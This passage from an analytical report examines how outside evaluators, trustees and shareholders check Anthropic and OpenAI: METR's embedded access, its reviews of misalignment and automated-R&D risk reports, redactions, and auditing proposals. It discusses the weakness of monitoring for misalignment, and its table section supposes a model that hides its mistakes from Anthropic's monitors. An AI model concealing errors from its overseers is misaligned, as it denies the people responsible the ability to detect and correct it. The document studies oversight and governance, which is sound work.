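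These answers make it hard to argue that the accord is what the public asked for. Its outside auditors might satisfy some of the 86%, but a majority in the *Wall Street Journal* poll wanted federal regulation immediately, and the accord contains none. Lawmakers can't tell from the answers whether to choose Warner's 45 days, Amodei's 90 or a licensed auditor, and few respondents will have thought about such details.

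## Anthropic's evaluators, trustees and shareholders

The White House accord calls for each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company. Anthropic had already gone further in September 2026, when Dario Amodei committed it to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Two months later Anthropic sold shares to the public under an unusual structure in which a trust elects most of the directors. The company has published a lot about both arrangements, so it is a good case for studying how far a developer can set up checks on itself.

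### What METR can see and publish

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR publishes its results. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

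Anthropic likens the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a public authority that charges the bank for supervision and can order it to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. METR has no power to give orders and stays only as long as Anthropic lets it. It does make its conclusions public, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

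METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but it accepts free use of the models it studies, and its work would be hard to do without them. In August, its updates page reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, roughly what Anthropic earned every nine hours in the third quarter.

Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines or depend on it for money or operations. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator, fits this description less well. The two companies had set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator that also earns money from selling a model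 has a reason to play down bad news about it. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Its other evaluators also get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Gyges says a financial auditor with such ties would have to withdraw. This is a fair objection to calling METR independent by accounting standards, but it does not show that METR will be lenient, and its published reviews of Anthropic have been fairly harsh.

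### What METR has found

In a risk report published in August, Anthropic said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

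METR called the July models low-risk because of their limited ability, which is uncomfortable for Anthropic because the company is working to make its models more capable. Claude Fable 5.2 came out 20 days after the review and set a record on Epoch AI's index. METR's reasoning has to be checked again for each stronger model.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in an earlier review in May. It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's February report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted a missing answer as a no when summarizing the results. Anthropic prepared changes to the report after the review. Outside reviewers with the right documents can evidently catch mistakes and get some of them corrected.

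The October review was modest. METR had agreed to it before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, and worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

METR had much better access for its next assessment but published a less complete report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted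 for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it was not allowed to discuss.

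The missing evidence matters because the public numbers are consistent with a wide range of conclusions. METR estimated from test scores that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An acceleration of 1.1 would be a minor change, while 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress at the old pace in one year. Readers have to trust that the evidence they can't see supports METR's choice of about two.

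METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish this view but had no power to make Anthropic adopt it.

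### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly accepted METR's conclusions but refused to provide the full report or the missing information. White admitted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off".

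Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that publication might help competitors, but pointed out that this did not justify withholding the report from a committee that would not publish it. The added risk of a leak, which Anthropic could raise in reply, seems small compared with the committee's interest in the subject, especially as Anthropic had already shown the material to METR.

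A Commons committee can formally demand documents but has few practical ways to punish an American company that refuses. In 2018 another committee obtained internal Facebook papers only because a businessman who had them was visiting London, where the committee could order him to hand them over. In Bovens's terms, Byrne's committee is a public forum that can question Anthropic and judge its answers in public. But it lacks the evidence it needs to judge them well, and METR, which has seen that evidence, does not act for the public.

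### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own version in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Using four organisations with different skills, rather than relying mainly on one, means that one may notice what another misses and that OpenAI could not end all outside scrutiny by falling out with a single evaluator. But an agreed scope can leave gaps between them, much as METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

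The right to request a delay could also matter, because a warning that arrives a month after a model's release is of limited use to people deciding whether to buy it. A request is still weaker than a veto.

Few organisations can do this work. METR now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has a rare chance to compare them but also a lot to lose from a quarrel with either. Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models, is one of OpenAI's assessors, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was an early investor and owns part of it.

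### The trustees and the founders' share

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, a power that shareholders hold at most companies. Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company the main say over its leadership. *Fortune* reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to go public, that trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly.

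Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Choosing executives instead of filling the board with safety researchers may be sensible, since a board has to oversee a very large business, but it means the trustees' directors will not necessarily be more cautious than other directors.

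On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without giving up any of that share's power. Alphabet's founders, by contrast, lose votes when they sell their shares.

The founders' control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five would have to leave. The Trust's power has no end date, but the Trust can be amended. Anthropic explained in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, as a precaution in case the experiment went badly. Under a rule like that, the founders could block any change but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one.

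Supporters of this structure can point out that ordinary shareholders might otherwise force the company to put profit first. A fund that bought enough shares to elect new directors could demand faster releases and smaller safety teams. The Trust and the founders' share together make that nearly impossible, but they also make it nearly impossible for shareholders to force the company to be more cautious if the founders become reckless.

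### What an ordinary shareholder can change

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, in what the Associated Press described as the biggest initial public offering ever. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. A rough calculation shows how many votes the new owners bought, if every share except the founders' special one counts equally:

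- $83 × 1.17 ≈ $97 a share
- $1.75 trillion ÷ $97 ≈ 18 billion shares
- 980 million ÷ 18 billion ≈ 5.4% of the company
- 5.4% × 49.9% ≈ 2.7% of the votes

The exact figure depends on the other classes of stock, some of which carry no vote on ordinary matters. But the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9% if every other shareholder voted against them.

Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of Anthropic stock and thinks the company is releasing models too quickly. She cannot vote on a release, because companies do not put such decisions to shareholders, and she cannot help replace the directors the Trust elects. She can sell her shares, read the company's disclosures, and join a lawsuit if those disclosures misled her.

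The investor in Ohio also has one right that is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Both are public benefit corporations, so shareholders can sue directors who neglect the company's public purpose. Suing at OpenAI takes 2% of the shares because it is unlisted, while $2 million of shares is enough at Anthropic, which is listed. *Fortune* reported that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, which is roughly $120 a share. At that price, shareholders would need about 17,000 shares to sue, which two hundred investors like her could hold between them. They would probably lose, but the case might force Anthropic to explain in court how it balanced safety against profit.

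### Who could stop a release

| Body | Who appoints it | Financial interest | Who can remove it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's team | Anthropic invites METR | No fee; free use of models | Anthropic, by ending the access | No |
| Board of directors | Mostly the Trust | Usually paid by the company | Whoever elects each director | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | May not directly hold stock | The trustees, or a change to the Trust's rules | Only by choosing different directors |
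| Founders' company | The seven co-founders | Large shareholdings, mostly pledged | Nobody outside; control lapses when too few remain | Not by voting, though founders also run Anthropic |
| Ordinary shareholders | Anyone who buys a share | Their own investment | Does not apply | No |

If METR discovered, a week before a release, that a new model hides its mistakes from Anthropic's monitors, it would tell the company, and Amodei could postpone the release that afternoon. If he refused, the board could overrule him, but only if someone told the directors in time. The trustees could elect other directors, but would be very unlikely to do so within a week. METR could publish a warning, but Anthropic could remove technical details from it, so the public might learn that something was wrong without learning enough to judge how bad it was.

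*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first long stage of training, from November to January to improve security and alignment. Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he could delay the next model further if he was dissatisfied with progress by January.

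This partly meets the standard that Rosenbacke and colleagues set for a credible answer to who can say no. The answer must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. Amodei's announcement supplies the first three, and he has used the power. But no outsider could have made him use it, and none can make him keep to the 14-day wait. That wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants a law to require of everyone, presumably because a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

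Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the delay. The rise is weak evidence against Rosenbacke and colleagues' argument, because it reflects one day's trading in a newly listed, volatile stock and the delay is only six weeks. Investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

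### Private auditors with public supervision

Checks like these can start quickly. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic a month before Amodei publicly promised embedded evaluators, and their assessment came out a week after the work ended. They saw internal data and interviewed the people who produced it. California's attorney general says he got far less from OpenAI with a subpoena. METR also raised about seven times the federal AI testing centre's annual budget in six months. For now, a company that wants expert scrutiny will probably get more from METR than from any regulator.

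The public can neither choose nor dismiss Anthropic's evaluators, trustees or shareholders, and it has no say in whether Anthropic ends or narrows METR's access. Doing either would lead people to ask what Anthropic had to hide, but the company alone would decide whether to accept that suspicion.

Independence from voters can be acceptable. Judges and central bankers keep their posts even when the public dislikes their decisions, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, many people would hesitate to give whichever administration is in power full control of safety testing. But Anthropic's trustees choose each other and the company defined their powers, whereas elected officials appoint judges and central bankers, and laws define what they may do.

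*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests how to keep the private experts and add the missing public authority. Private auditors would examine developers, supervised by a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that inspects American financial auditors. The government would have to approve its standards, and it could bar an auditor whose work was poor. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job.

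The proposal also grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. The proposal's contributors consider this the best of current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second level, where auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. METR's recent work at Anthropic seems to be moving towards that level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

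Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would get more business if governments adopted the plan. But they also propose rules that would restrict their own employers, including a requirement to disclose every financial tie to the companies they examine. They call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a compulsory fee, as in banking, which a public body would collect from developers and pass on to the auditors.

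The plan would have helped Byrne too. Auditors could give the public a shortened report and send the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A government official could then check whether the unpublished evidence supported the published conclusion, and a law could let that official hold back a release during the check. Voters who thought the official too timid or too harsh could vote against the government at the next election.
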